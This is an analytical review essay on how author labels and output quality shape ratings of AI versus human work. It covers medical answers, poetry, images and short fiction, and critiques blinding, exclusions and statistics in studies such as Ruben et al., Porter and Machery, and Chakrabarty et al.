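On average, the output effect is 1.02 points in the chatbot's favour, more than three times the label effect of 0.30 points in favour of answers labelled as a physician's. With honest labels, the chatbot would have led by 0.72 points (3.30 − 2.58). Ratings of quality, trust, liking and general goodness followed the same pattern, with output effects of 0.8 to 1.0 and label effects of 0.2 to 0.4. The label mattered most for trust. Labels also affect how people rate fiction, though the size of the effect may differ.

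The label effect is less certain than these figures suggest. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people but analysed only 1,454. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check, could not summarise the question accurately or could not say who had supposedly written the answer. The last rule is risky because people may forget or overlook one label more often than the other. Of those who remained, 978 had seen the physician label and only 476 the chatbot label. If the team assigned equal numbers to each label, about 79% of the physician-label group and 38% of the chatbot-label group passed the checks.

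One possible explanation is that many people overlooked the chatbot label and assumed that a doctor had replied, since the instructions described a forum called AskDocs. The participants who noticed the label may have been more attentive or held stronger views about AI than those who missed it. The label effect would then partly reflect a difference between the two groups. The output effect is more reliable, because within each label similar numbers of participants read chatbot and physician answers, so the exclusions evidently had little to do with who wrote the text.

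Another set of averages in the article is hard to reconcile with the table. To check whether they had replicated the Reddit study, Ruben and colleagues compared the two answers to each question and reported average empathy ratings of 3.25 for the chatbot and 2.60 for the physicians. If these came from the same ratings as the table, the chatbot's average would have to fall between its two group averages, 3.30 and 3.65, however many people were in each group. Instead it is lower than both, and the physicians' 2.60 is higher than both of their group averages.

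Judging by the statistical tests, this comparison used 64 questions and the analysis of labels used about 60. If both labels had equal weight, dropping four questions could not explain the discrepancy, because those four chatbot answers would have needed an average rating below 1, the lowest possible score. The article does not explain the discrepancy. The chatbot was rated higher in both analyses, by 0.65 points in one and about 1.0 in the other.

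Ruben and colleagues also investigated why the chatbot's answers seemed more empathetic. Eleven student coders, who did not know that AI was involved, scored each answer for 13 features on a scale from 1 to 3. The chatbot's answers contained more reassurance, more acknowledgement of feelings and more signs of having listened. The answers differed most in how hurried they seemed. The physicians' answers averaged 2.42 and the chatbot's 1.11. Some of the output effect therefore comes from comparing ChatGPT with volunteer physicians who seemed rushed.

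If the evaluators of the Reddit answers recognised the chatbot and reacted as Ruben's participants did, recognition would have reduced the chatbot's lead in empathy rather than created it. In Hannover the same reaction would have helped the physicians, but a label effect on quality of about 0.2 points is far smaller than the 3-point gap between the median marks. This assumes that physicians judging work in their own field react to an AI much as paid online participants do, which may be wrong.

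### Patients and clinicians as judges

Ratings of empathy also depend on who is judging. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used text consultations, which are much closer to ordinary practice than posts on a public forum. Seventeen Chinese oncologists supplied 4,257 records of consultations with cancer patients, and GPT-4 answered the same messages. A panel of three oncologists and a panel of 20 cancer patients rated both sets of answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that each panel rated "great" or "excellent" for empathy.

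| Type of message | Panel | Chatbot's answers | Physicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining symptoms or test results | Oncologists | 76% | 6% |
| Explaining symptoms or test results | Patients | 57% | 62% |
| Deciding on treatment | Oncologists | 47% | 30% |
| Deciding on treatment | Patients | 17% | 70% |

The oncologists found the chatbot more empathetic, but the patients found the physicians more empathetic, especially when the message concerned treatment. Bai and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's long answers may have seemed caring to physicians but made the main point hard for patients to find. Health professionals also judged empathy in the Reddit study, so their ratings may not reflect what patients would feel.

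The chatbot had a disadvantage in this comparison. The oncologists already knew many of the patients, so these patients left out parts of their history. The chatbot saw only what the patients had typed and could not ask follow-up questions. The team removed disclaimers and advice to see a doctor from the chatbot's answers but did not change their length or style, so the patients may have recognised the answers as the chatbot's and trusted them less.

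Evidence from other studies is mixed on whether clinicians generally rate chatbots more favorably than patients do. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), clinical evaluators gave 98 conversations between patients and AMIE, Google's medical AI, somewhat higher ratings than the patients did. But Ruben's lay participants preferred the chatbot to the physicians. Her team also cites a small rheumatology study in which 17 patients rated the chatbot and physicians about equally, while four rheumatologists rated the chatbot lower.

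### Blinded ratings and undisclosed AI

Another way to look for a label effect is to compare ratings made with and without blinding. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, five hospital physicians rated 75 AI answers while knowing the source. They later rated another 75 without knowing which of the four answers to each question came from a human researcher. The median overall rating was 4.0 out of 5 both times.

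This is weak evidence that knowing the source made no difference, because the two sets of answers differed in other ways. The blinded stage used new clinical problems. In the unblinded stage, the physicians questioned the AI systems themselves, up to ten times per problem, and read the unedited output. In the blinded stage, trained researchers prompted the systems, and the team gave every answer a similar layout, length and style. Better prompting or tidier answers could have raised the ratings while removing the AI label lowered them. The team had also calculated that it could detect a difference of 0.26 to 0.52 points, depending on how much the ratings varied, so it might have missed a label effect as small as Ruben's. A better test would use the same answers and randomly reveal or conceal their source.

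The study also gives a reason to be wary of satisfaction as a measure of quality. About 65% of the sources cited by GPT-o1, one of the AI systems, did not exist, but this did not lower the physicians' satisfaction with its answers. The human answers cited only real sources but did not get significantly higher overall ratings.

In *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, Fujiki, Kodera and colleagues (2026) did not tell their judges that an AI had written any of the answers. They gave a version of GPT-4 the Japanese guidelines on cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. Ten non-specialist physicians wrote 71 questions, and the AI and a cardiologist answered each one. The same ten physicians preferred the AI's answer 81.1% of the time, and three cardiologists who had written none of the answers preferred it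 83.6% of the time.

Not telling judges that AI is involved may reduce the label effect, but judges can still recognise a style. The AI's answers were longer, and 84.5% of them contained a bulleted or numbered list, compared with 4.2% of the cardiologists'. Each judge read 71 pairs, enough to notice the pattern. Fujiki and colleagues acknowledge that judges could have inferred that an AI was involved. They did not ask judges to guess the source of the answers, so the extent of any unblinding is unknown.

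Lists may also have helped the AI without revealing that it wrote the answers, because readers often find lists easier to use. That would be an output effect, but a cardiologist could get the same benefit by using lists. The non-specialists varied widely, with one preferring the AI 31% of the time and another 97%. The three cardiologists were much more consistent (83% to 85%) and rated the AI's answers higher for accuracy, but the study did not systematically check for false statements. When the team later asked about two newer drugs that the guidelines did not cover, the AI named the wrong clinical trial for one and gave outdated approval information for the other.

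### Blinding a live consultation

A consultation is harder to blind than a written answer, because the patient can ask questions and notice how the other side responds. Google's researchers have tried to blind consultations in several tests of the chatbot AMIE. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), trained actors played patients in 149 invented cases. They discussed each case by text chat with AMIE and with a primary care physician, in random order, without being told which was which. The researchers instructed both the physicians and AMIE not to reveal their identity or whether they were human. During AMIE's training, an AI critic gave feedback on its practice conversations, and one of the criteria was that its replies should not reveal that the doctor was a chatbot.

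A blinded specialist then assessed both consultations for each case in random order. The specialists had the correct diagnosis for each case, so they did not have to judge the diagnoses by how competent each side sounded. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), three specialists assessed every consultation, so the result depends less on one person's taste. These designs are stronger than a test in which a few authors rate pairs of written answers, but they still rely on the actors and specialists not recognising AMIE from its speed, fluency or phrasing. Most physicians are also not used to seeing patients by text chat.

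Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, moved the comparison to video calls. AMIE could see and hear the actors but had no face, so the team asked the ten physicians to turn their cameras off. Across 100 cases, clinical evaluators rated AMIE as good as or better than the physicians at history-taking, diagnosis, management and physical examination. The actors preferred AMIE for assessing and explaining conditions, and the physicians for rapport and partnership.

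Turning the cameras off removed an obvious clue, but it also prevented the physicians from using facial expressions to build rapport. The physicians still scored higher on rapport, and might have scored even higher with their cameras on. The actors could still hear who they were talking to, and may have recognised AMIE because it waited for a pause before it replied. If they did, their preference for the physicians' rapport could be partly a label effect.

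## Poems judged by general readers

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, asked 1,634 general readers whether a person or an AI had written each of ten poems. The readers were right in 46.6% of 16,340 judgments, slightly below chance. The AI was ChatGPT-3.5, whose medical answers the evaluators in Hannover recognised almost every time. In a second experiment, readers who did not know the source rated the AI's poems higher than poems by Shakespeare, Dickinson and others.

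### The two experiments

Porter and Machery used four English poets (Geoffrey Chaucer, William Shakespeare, Samuel Butler and Lord Byron) and six born in America (Emily Dickinson, Walt Whitman, T. S. Eliot, Sylvia Plath, Allen Ginsberg and Dorothea Lasky). They picked five fairly short and less famous poems by each. They asked ChatGPT for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five it produced for each, whatever their quality. In the first experiment, each reader saw the five real poems and five imitations for one poet, in random order.

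Because the researchers kept the first five poems, they could not favour the AI by choosing its best work, but they also included some lines that ChatGPT had not composed. In a reply to the study, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out that one of the Chaucer imitations is a passage from the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*, and that one of the Dickinson imitations begins with a whole stanza of Dickinson's. A reader who recognised Chaucer's lines and answered "human" would have been marked wrong. Such cases are too rare to explain the overall result.

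Most of the readers knew little about poetry. About 90% read it a few times a year or less, and two thirds were "not familiar at all" with their assigned poet. Readers with more experience did not do measurably better.

In the second experiment, 696 other people rated ten poems from 1 to 7 on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Five of the poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, and the other five were imitations of the remaining poets. Porter and Machery told one group that each poem was by a named poet, told another that each was by an AI program, and told a third nothing about authorship. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study (2024), people who were told the poems were by AI rated them lower on 13 of the 14 qualities than people who were told they were by humans, regardless of who had written them.

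*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the human label added 0.81 points to ratings of how good the poem was. But that label always came with a poet's name, so the poet's reputation may explain part of the effect.

The 230 readers in the third group also guessed the source of each poem just after rating it. The table shows their ratings and guesses, and a blinding index calculated from the guesses.

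| | AI's poems | Poets' poems |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating for how good the poem was | 5.30 | 4.18 |
| Share of guesses that a human wrote it | 61% | 55% |
| Blinding index | −0.22 | 0.10 |

The AI's lead of 1.12 points is large, but it comes from just ten poems. No reader compared a poet with an imitation of the same poet, so some of the gap may be due to which poets were imitated and which were represented by their own work. Davis also notes that the real poems tend to be difficult, and suggests that readers might have liked more popular poets, such as Tennyson, Kipling or Frost, better. The experiment is good evidence that people who seldom read poetry preferred these simple imitations to these difficult human poems, but weak evidence that they would prefer AI poetry to human poetry in general.

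### A simple rule for telling the poems apart

Davis found that nearly all of ChatGPT's poems had the same form. Most consisted of four-line stanzas in a regular metre, rhyming either AABB (the first line with the second, the third with the fourth) or ABAB (alternate lines). Davis therefore proposed attributing a poem to ChatGPT if it has four-line stanzas with either rhyme scheme, or if it is a Shakespearean sonnet or a single couplet, and attributing it to a poet otherwise.

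The rule correctly classifies 87.8% of ChatGPT's poems, excluding the Chaucer quotation, and 88% of the human-written ones. That gives a blinding index of about 0.76 for each set. The readers' accuracy of 46.6% corresponds to an index of −0.07.

Davis devised the rule after studying these poems, so it would probably do worse on new ones. As a partial check, Davis applied it to an anthology of 702 poems and found it 85% accurate. The anthology dates from 1987 and contains no AI poems, so this check measures only how often the rule misclassifies human poems as AI. The rule also can't distinguish Shakespeare's five poems from the five imitations, because all ten are sonnets of the same form. It classifies them all as ChatGPT's, so it is correct for five of the ten. For the other nine poets, it is correct about 92% of the time.

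The word "indistinguishable" in the title of Porter and Machery's paper is therefore true only for the readers they tested. In any study that uses a blinding index as a safety check, an index near 0 shows only that one group of judges did not correctly identify the sources. The outputs may still contain an obvious tell that judges could use if they knew what to look for.

### Why readers missed the pattern

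To use a tell, a reader has to notice it and know whether it indicates a human or an AI author. Someone who noticed that half of the poems rhymed neatly still had to decide whether the AI had written that half or the other half. Davis expects that readers would have scored very high if they had first seen five labelled examples of each kind, but this is untested.

Rhyme may have misled many readers. Lit Hub's *On the Report of Poetry's Death* observes that rhyme is a formal feature anyone can recognise, and that it may have favoured ChatGPT. A person who rarely reads poetry may expect a real poem to rhyme and take an irregular one for a machine's mistake. But poets break patterns on purpose. In Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, Porter says that Dickinson sometimes does this with rhyme, and that the AI's imitations of her never did.

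The five poems that readers were least likely to think human were all by human poets. Readers most often attributed Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", a satire on a newspaper's readers, to AI. One participant complained, in capitals, that it didn't make sense or "COME FROM SOMEONE THAT HAS FEELINGS". Judges can make similar mistakes about a chatbot in live conversation.

An average near 50% can also occur when readers see the difference clearly. Suppose every reader sorted the ten poems perfectly into two piles, but half the readers swapped the labels. The average would be 50%, the same as for guessing. Reporting individual scores would distinguish the two cases, because these readers would get either 0 or 10 right, while about nine in ten guessers would get between 3 and 7.

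Porter and Machery's explanation is that inexperienced readers enjoy the AI's poems more because the poems are simple, so their mood or theme is easy to find. In the first experiment, readers used phrases like "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems than about the AI's. Porter and Machery suggest that readers expect to prefer human poetry, so they take their enjoyment of a poem as a sign that a person wrote it.

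Davis agrees that simplicity explains the preference, despite finding the AI's poems banal. The claim that readers inferred authorship from enjoyment needs separate evidence.

### Favourites and human authorship

Chen and colleagues looked for that evidence among the 230 readers who saw the poems without labels. For each extra point a reader gave a poem, the probability that the reader guessed "human" was 11.5 percentage points higher. This estimate adjusts for some readers guessing "human" more often than others and for some poems seeming more human to everyone. The increase was almost the same for the AI's poems (11.7 points) and the poets' poems (11.4 points).

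Liking a poem was a poor guide to who wrote it, because readers liked the AI's poems more. Chen and colleagues found that, within each poem, each extra point of rating went with an increase of 11.5 percentage points in "human" guesses. At that rate, the AI's lead of 1.12 points in ratings should have put its poems about 13 percentage points ahead in "human" guesses, but they were only 6 ahead. Perhaps something else about the AI's poems made them seem less human, though not enough to cancel the effect of the readers' enjoyment. If so, the readers were picking up a little real information about the source. But this assumes that the relationship within each poem also holds between poems, and ten poems are too few to check that.

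Far more data exist for pictures. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander posted 50 pictures, 26 of them made with AI, and asked readers to say which were human. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports a median score of 60% among about 11,000 people. Alexander had made the test hard by leaving out AI pictures with garbled text, misshapen hands or the familiar look of one popular image generator. He also left out human pictures of subjects that AI handles badly. The score therefore doesn't show how well people would do with ordinary AI images.

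With most of the telltale signs of AI gone, people judged by style, although Alexander had warned them not to. Alexander estimated that if half the pictures in each style had been human-made, people would have called 75% of the nineteenth-century paintings human, but only 31% of the digital pictures. They also misread a clue that Alexander had left in to see how people would react. An 1827 painting by Ingres shows a temple with Homer's name on it in Greek, which looks like gibberish to an English reader. About 60% of people attributed the painting to AI.

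After judging all the pictures, people named their favourite. From the full file of 11,123 responses, Chen and colleagues focused on the 9,152 people who had named a favourite and judged its source. Of these people, 76.6% thought their favourite was made by a human, while others thought the same pictures were human-made 54.6% of the time. After allowing for differences between people and between pictures, Chen and colleagues found that people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite.

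The association was positive for all 50 pictures. It was about as strong for AI favourites (21.8 points) as for human ones (22.4), so it does not simply reflect people recognising great human art. It also held among people who said they had seen none of the pictures before. Of those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of that group believed a human had made it.

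### Does belief cause liking, or liking cause belief?

People may like a work more because they believe that a person made it. The labelled groups in the poetry experiment support this, since a human label raised ratings by 0.81 points. The difference was similar among readers who saw no labels, where poems that a reader believed to be human scored 0.89 points higher than poems the same reader attributed to AI. In the art test, the association between liking a work and judging it human was also stronger among people who disliked AI art (24.8 points) than among those who liked it most (16.6 points), as we would expect if people enjoy a work less when they suspect that AI made it.

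Porter and Machery suggest the reverse, that readers take their liking for a poem as evidence that a human wrote it. This would explain why the association persists among people who admire AI art, though they might still value human work more. Some readers nearly state this inference. One explained a "human" guess with the comment "It was beautifully written." Chen and colleagues searched the comments from Porter and Machery's first experiment for words about beauty, emotion, creativity and similar merits. When a comment contained such words, the guess was "human" 90% of the time. But only 8.5% of the comments contained them, and a keyword search misclassifies some comments.

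Perhaps neither judgment affects the other. A reader who senses a purpose behind a poem may both enjoy it more and think that a person wrote it. Or readers may want their answers to be consistent, which would make them reluctant to call a poem wonderful and also credit it to a machine, whichever judgment they make first.

The poetry readers rated each poem before guessing its source, while the art test asked for a favourite after all the guesses. People's preferences were associated with their guesses in both. Chen and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Rebecca Chamberlain and others that randomised the order of the questions for 65 people looking at 60 images. People gave lower ratings to images they took for computer-generated, whichever question came first. This rules out an explanation that depends on one particular order, but others remain possible. A reader can suspect an AI long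 before anyone asks about it, and the wish to be consistent can affect answers in either order.

A better test would change either how much readers like a poem or whether they believe a human wrote it, and then measure the effect on the other. Labeling poems as human or AI changes belief. Labels show that belief can affect liking, but not that it accounts for the whole association. To change liking, a researcher could try to raise readers' enjoyment without altering the poem, for example by playing pleasant music, and then remind some readers that the music may be affecting their mood. Earlier research found that people rely less on a mood once they know its source. The reminder should therefore weaken the association between ratings and guesses if readers use enjoyment as evidence of a human author, but make little difference if belief drives liking.

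Chen and colleagues, who propose this kind of experiment, warn that the reminder could change how people read or what they believe about the source, so they would want a comparison group that gets a different reminder. Having some readers guess the source without rating the poem would also help, since they would have no earlier answer to be consistent with.

### What readers believe when nobody tells them

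Readers can still form a belief about a poem's source when it is hidden. In Porter and Machery's second experiment, the consent page announced a study of perceptions of authorship in poetry. The readers who saw no labels also had to choose between "human" and "AI" after every poem, so from the second poem onwards they knew the question was coming and were looking out for AI as they rated.

As in the acupuncture trial, beliefs about who produced the work were nearly balanced between the two sides, so they could explain little of the difference in ratings. Readers took the AI's poems for human 6 percentage points more often than the poets' poems, and they rated poems they believed to be human 0.89 points higher. Multiplying the two gives about 0.05 points, so almost all of the AI's 1.12-point lead is an output effect, at least for these ten poems.

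The distortion would have been much larger if the readers had known Davis's rule. If they had correctly identified 90% of the poems on each side, they would have believed that 10% of the AI's poems and 90% of the poets' poems were human. With the same 0.89-point difference, those beliefs would have lowered the AI's ratings by about 0.7 points relative to the poets'. Readers who aren't told the source could therefore rate the same poems quite differently if they were better at guessing it.

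Researchers can reduce the problem by not mentioning AI until the ratings are finished. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) did this with short moral arguments, some written by an AI and some by people. After participants had compared the quality of the passages, the researchers asked who they thought had written them. Only seven people (2.5%) suggested an AI, while 153 guessed undergraduates. The researchers then tested whether participants could identify the source.

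### Later poetry tests

Tests with newer models and other languages have produced similar results, though all of them are small. Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, had GPT-4.5 add a stanza to existing Czech poems and compared it with the poet's own next stanza. The 126 readers identified the source correctly 45.8% of the time. They did worst on modern poetry, at 40.2%, where the AI often added rhymes although the poets had used free verse. As with GPT-3.5, a visible difference in form did not help readers identify the AI.

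The Czech readers guessed the source of each stanza before saying how much they liked it. They gave higher ratings to stanzas they had attributed to a person, although they liked the AI's stanzas more on average. Marklová and colleagues say that their data cannot show whether belief about the source affected liking or the reverse.

*Creating a digital poet* (Tohar, Hayat and Leshem, 2026) tested readers with more training. The researchers spent seven months coaching GPT-4 to write Hebrew poetry, then showed its work and poems by established poets to 50 humanities students and graduates. Readers judged the human poems to be human-written 54% of the time and judged the AI poems to be human-written 52% of the time. The researchers had selected 18 of 30 AI poems for variety, so the test is weaker evidence of what the model writes unaided. With only 300 judgments, the confidence interval for the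 difference runs from −14 to +18 percentage points. The readers may have had a modest ability to tell the poems apart that the test was too small to detect.

In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026), 16 people judged English poems by human authors and three freely available models. They identified about 45% of the AI poems and 42.5% of the human ones. The team had removed long dashes, which many people regard as a sign of AI.

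In *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), four readers who had studied classical Chinese poetry at school for over ten years each judged 600 poems. They were poor at telling AI poems from human ones, and some detection software did better. As with Davis's rule, the poems differed in ways that the readers could not use.

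## Short fiction: author labels and trained readers

Researchers studying short stories have mostly used plainer labels than the poets' names in the poetry experiment, and they too find that readers rate a story lower if they think an AI wrote it. Outside the laboratory, Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that authors have lost publishing deals after being accused of using AI. Researchers have also compared trained writers with the general public as judges of the same fiction task, and the two groups disagreed.

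### True and false labels

*Bot or not* (Sears and Weisberg, 2026) used six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. According to *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, each of 1,682 adults read one story labeled as written by a human or by an AI, and some of the labels were false. Readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, and a human label raised ratings by about 3% (*If the stories written by AI are more in line*, Il Foglio, 2026). If the two effects add up, accurate labels would have cut the AI's lead in quality to about 3%.

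Three stories each from ChatGPT and human writers are too few to support a general claim about its fiction, because one dull human story could account for much of the gap. The label effect is more trustworthy, since the same stories appeared under both labels.

Another 905 adults each read two stories on the same theme, one by a human and one by an AI, and tried to pick the human's. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other (blinding indices of −0.22 and 0.04). Sears and Weisberg describe this as no better than chance, but 39% is worse than chance. If about half of the 905 took part in each experiment, people who were only guessing would almost never score so low. Readers in that experiment apparently noticed a difference but misinterpreted it, perhaps because they enjoyed the AI's story more and took that as a sign of a human author. People who said they knew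 a lot about AI did better, while those who said they knew a lot about literature did not.

In a study without labels, this mistake would raise the AI's ratings by less than 1%, assuming a label effect of 3%. Readers would attribute 61% of the AI's stories and 39% of the human ones to a human.

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, found a label effect that was larger relative to the output effect. They used thirty passages from an English translation of *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles, including a sonnet, a dream and a Cockney version. For each passage, they gave GPT-4 the plainest version of the story and a brief instruction, such as to rewrite it as science fiction. Each of 556 people then compared five pairs, each with one passage by Queneau and one by GPT-4, and chose the passage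 that better matched the intended style. Some saw no labels and no mention of AI, some saw true labels, and some saw swapped labels.

| Labels | How often people chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| True | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

Haverals and Martin report a bias of 13.7 percentage points, the gap between the results with swapped and true labels. This counts the label effect twice, because true labels hurt the AI and swapped labels help it. The midpoint of the two results is 54.7%, close to the 55.3% without labels. The output effect therefore favored the AI by about 5 points, and the label effect favored whichever passage carried the human label by about 7 points. With the true labels, this turned a modest win for GPT-4 into roughly a tie.

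The human label named Queneau and the translator, so prestige may have influenced people here as well. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and the effect persisted, but they tested only AI models this time. In the main experiment, the models had shown a stronger label effect than people did, so they are a poor substitute for human readers. The small preference for GPT-4 without labels is also less certain than it looks, because the confidence intervals appear to treat all 2,780 choices as independent, although each person made five.

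### Sixteen attempts to remove the penalty

Most of the evidence on labels comes from one team. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 preregistered experiments, run between March 2023 and June 2024 with 27,491 participants. Participants read a piece of writing, nearly always by ChatGPT, that was randomly labeled as the work of an AI or a person. In all but the first experiment, the label described that person as "a participant in a prior study", so fame cannot explain the results. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* gives the average penalty for the AI label as 6.2%.

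The team looked for conditions in which the penalty disappeared by varying the narrator's perspective, the emotional tone and the characters, and by having some participants first read an article about what AI can do. The few exceptions they found did not replicate. In one experiment, the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens, but the next experiment did not confirm this. In another, giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty larger, but two repeats found no such effect. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) had found a penalty for poems but a negligible one for short stories in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, an early report that they later withdrew. Their later experiments found a penalty for stories too.

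The penalty also applies to stories written by people. In the last experiment, the team used five competition-winning stories by human writers. The AI label lowered the stories' appeal by 0.39 points, and so did a label saying that a person had written them with an AI's help. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes a similar result from other researchers, whose readers gave poor ratings to stories with an AI label whether a person or ChatGPT had written them.

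Exclusions are less of a worry here than in Ruben and colleagues' study of medical answers, because Raj and colleagues kept at least 86% of participants in every experiment. But their design could not measure an output effect, because everyone in a comparison read the same text. Raj says in Dolan (2026), *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that the experiments do not address the quality of AI writing at all.

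The next table compares the three sets of results. The units differ, so only comparisons within a row are exact.

| Study | Output effect (AI's advantage) | Label effect (human label's advantage) |
|---|---|---|
| *Bot or not* | 6% for quality, 8% for engagement | About 3% |
| Haverals and Martin | About 5 points of choices | About 7 points of choices |
| Raj and colleagues | Not measured | 6.2% |

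For short fiction, the label effect and the output effect are of broadly similar size, so the winner in a blind study could easily differ from the winner in a study with honest labels. The label mattered less for medical answers, where the output effect was more than three times the label effect.

### Is the penalty a bias?

The penalty is a bias only if readers are making a mistake, which depends on what the researcher asked them. Haverals and Martin asked which passage better matched a style. Whether Queneau wrote a passage does not affect how Cockney it is, so people who changed their answers because of the label were biased. Haverals and Martin also report that evaluators praised or criticised the same features depending on who they thought had written the passage.

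Asking how much someone enjoyed a story is different. A person who reads fiction partly to find out how someone else sees the world has good reason to get less from a story that nobody lived through or imagined. This preference for human authorship involves no error about the text. Similarly, Weisberg argues in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that writing serves purposes such as self-expression and reflection as well as producing something to read.

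Raj and colleagues' explanation fits this view. In every experiment that measured how authentic the writing seemed, lower authenticity ratings statistically accounted for the penalty. But several other ratings often did too, including how much readers liked the author and how well they thought the author understood feelings, which weakens the support for this explanation. A reader who dislikes a story may mark it down on every scale, in which case none of those ratings identifies the cause.

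One of their experiments came close to testing whether the penalty was a bias or a preference. The team told half the participants to judge the writing's artistry and the other half to judge its objective quality and coherence. Coherence does not depend on the author, so a pure preference for human authorship should have mattered less in the second group. The penalty was about the same in both groups. But both groups answered the same questions about how appealing the writing was, so the second group may not have been rating coherence.

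People's behavior can differ from their ratings. In an experiment by Abel and a colleague, an AI label lowered people's assessments of a story but did not change how long they spent reading it or what they would give up to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing over AI writing. A strong preference for human authors should have affected those choices. Perhaps people were curious about what an AI would write, or like to express support for human authors when they don't have to give anything up. In an experiment by Raj and colleagues, participants could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another sample. The label had no clear effect on that choice, but it had not clearly lowered ratings in that experiment either.

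The penalty is probably a mixture of the two. Researchers measuring the quality of the prose should hide the source, because any reaction to the label would be an error in that measurement. If they want to know what people would buy, they should label the stories truthfully, because buyers are entitled to care about authorship.

### Trained writers and general readers

So far the judges have been members of the public. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, list earlier comparisons of AI and human creative writing and suggest that differences between readers help explain why the results conflict. AI beat human writers when average readers judged, but lost to professional writers in both comparisons judged by literary experts. The studies also differed in their texts and writers, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

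Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, gave the same judging task to 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing and 516 college-educated members of the public. The MFA writers also wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, received the same instructions. Readers then saw one human and one AI passage, unlabelled and in random positions, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

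For 30 of the authors, the team also fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained the existing model further) on that author's complete works and repeated the comparison. The table shows how often each group chose the AI's passage.

| Readers | Question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA-trained | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
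| General | Better written | 57% | 70% |

The figures for the prompted models are approximate conversions from odds ratios, the form in which Chakrabarty and colleagues report their main results. Odds ratios make the preferences look larger than they are. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe a six- to eight-fold preference for human passages among the trained readers, but they divide the AI's odds of winning by the human's. Because every win for one is a loss for the other, the result is the square of the ordinary odds. Readers who choose the human passage 71% of the time prefer it by about 2.5 to 1, and 2.5 squared is about 6.

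Fine-tuning therefore reversed the trained readers' verdict on both questions, though their preference for the AI's writing quality was slight (58%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 63%). The result for style is much clearer, but it is also less surprising because the model had trained on everything the author had published. With both groups of readers pooled, the fine-tuned AI won more than half of the comparisons on style for 29 of the 30 authors, and on quality for 28.

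The trained readers were contaminated judges because they had also written the human passages. None judged their own work, but they compared writing by their classmates and competitors with the output of a machine that might take their livelihood. This could have inflated their preference for human writing over the prompted AI. Their preference for the fine-tuned AI is more convincing because it went against their own interests.

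The human writing used for comparison also limits what the result shows. The expert writers were imitating another author in a short passage, which is not how they normally write or what made Han Kang or Rushdie famous. Beating them at imitation does not show that an AI can write as well as the authors they imitated, or as well as the experts would in their own voices.

### Did fine-tuning remove faults or tells?

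Chakrabarty and colleagues ran all the passages through Pangram, an AI-writing detector. It flagged 97% of the prompted AI's passages, 3% of the fine-tuned AI's and none of the human ones. A second detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted AI's passages and none of the fine-tuned AI's.

Two explanations of the reversal fit these figures. Prompted models may write badly in ways that trained readers notice, and fine-tuning may have fixed this. Or the trained readers may have recognised the prompted models' passages as AI-written and marked them down for that reason, but could no longer recognise AI passages after fine-tuning. If the second explanation is right, much of their original preference for human writing was a label effect.

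The explanations overlap, because some features both weaken the writing and suggest that an AI produced it. Clichés are bad writing whoever produces them, and a passage full of them may also make a reader think of ChatGPT. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that features of style, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for 16.4% of the link between a passage's detector score and the trained readers' dislike of it. After fine-tuning, the figure was 1.3%, not distinguishable from zero. They conclude that fine-tuning reduced the signs of AI style rather than merely masking them.

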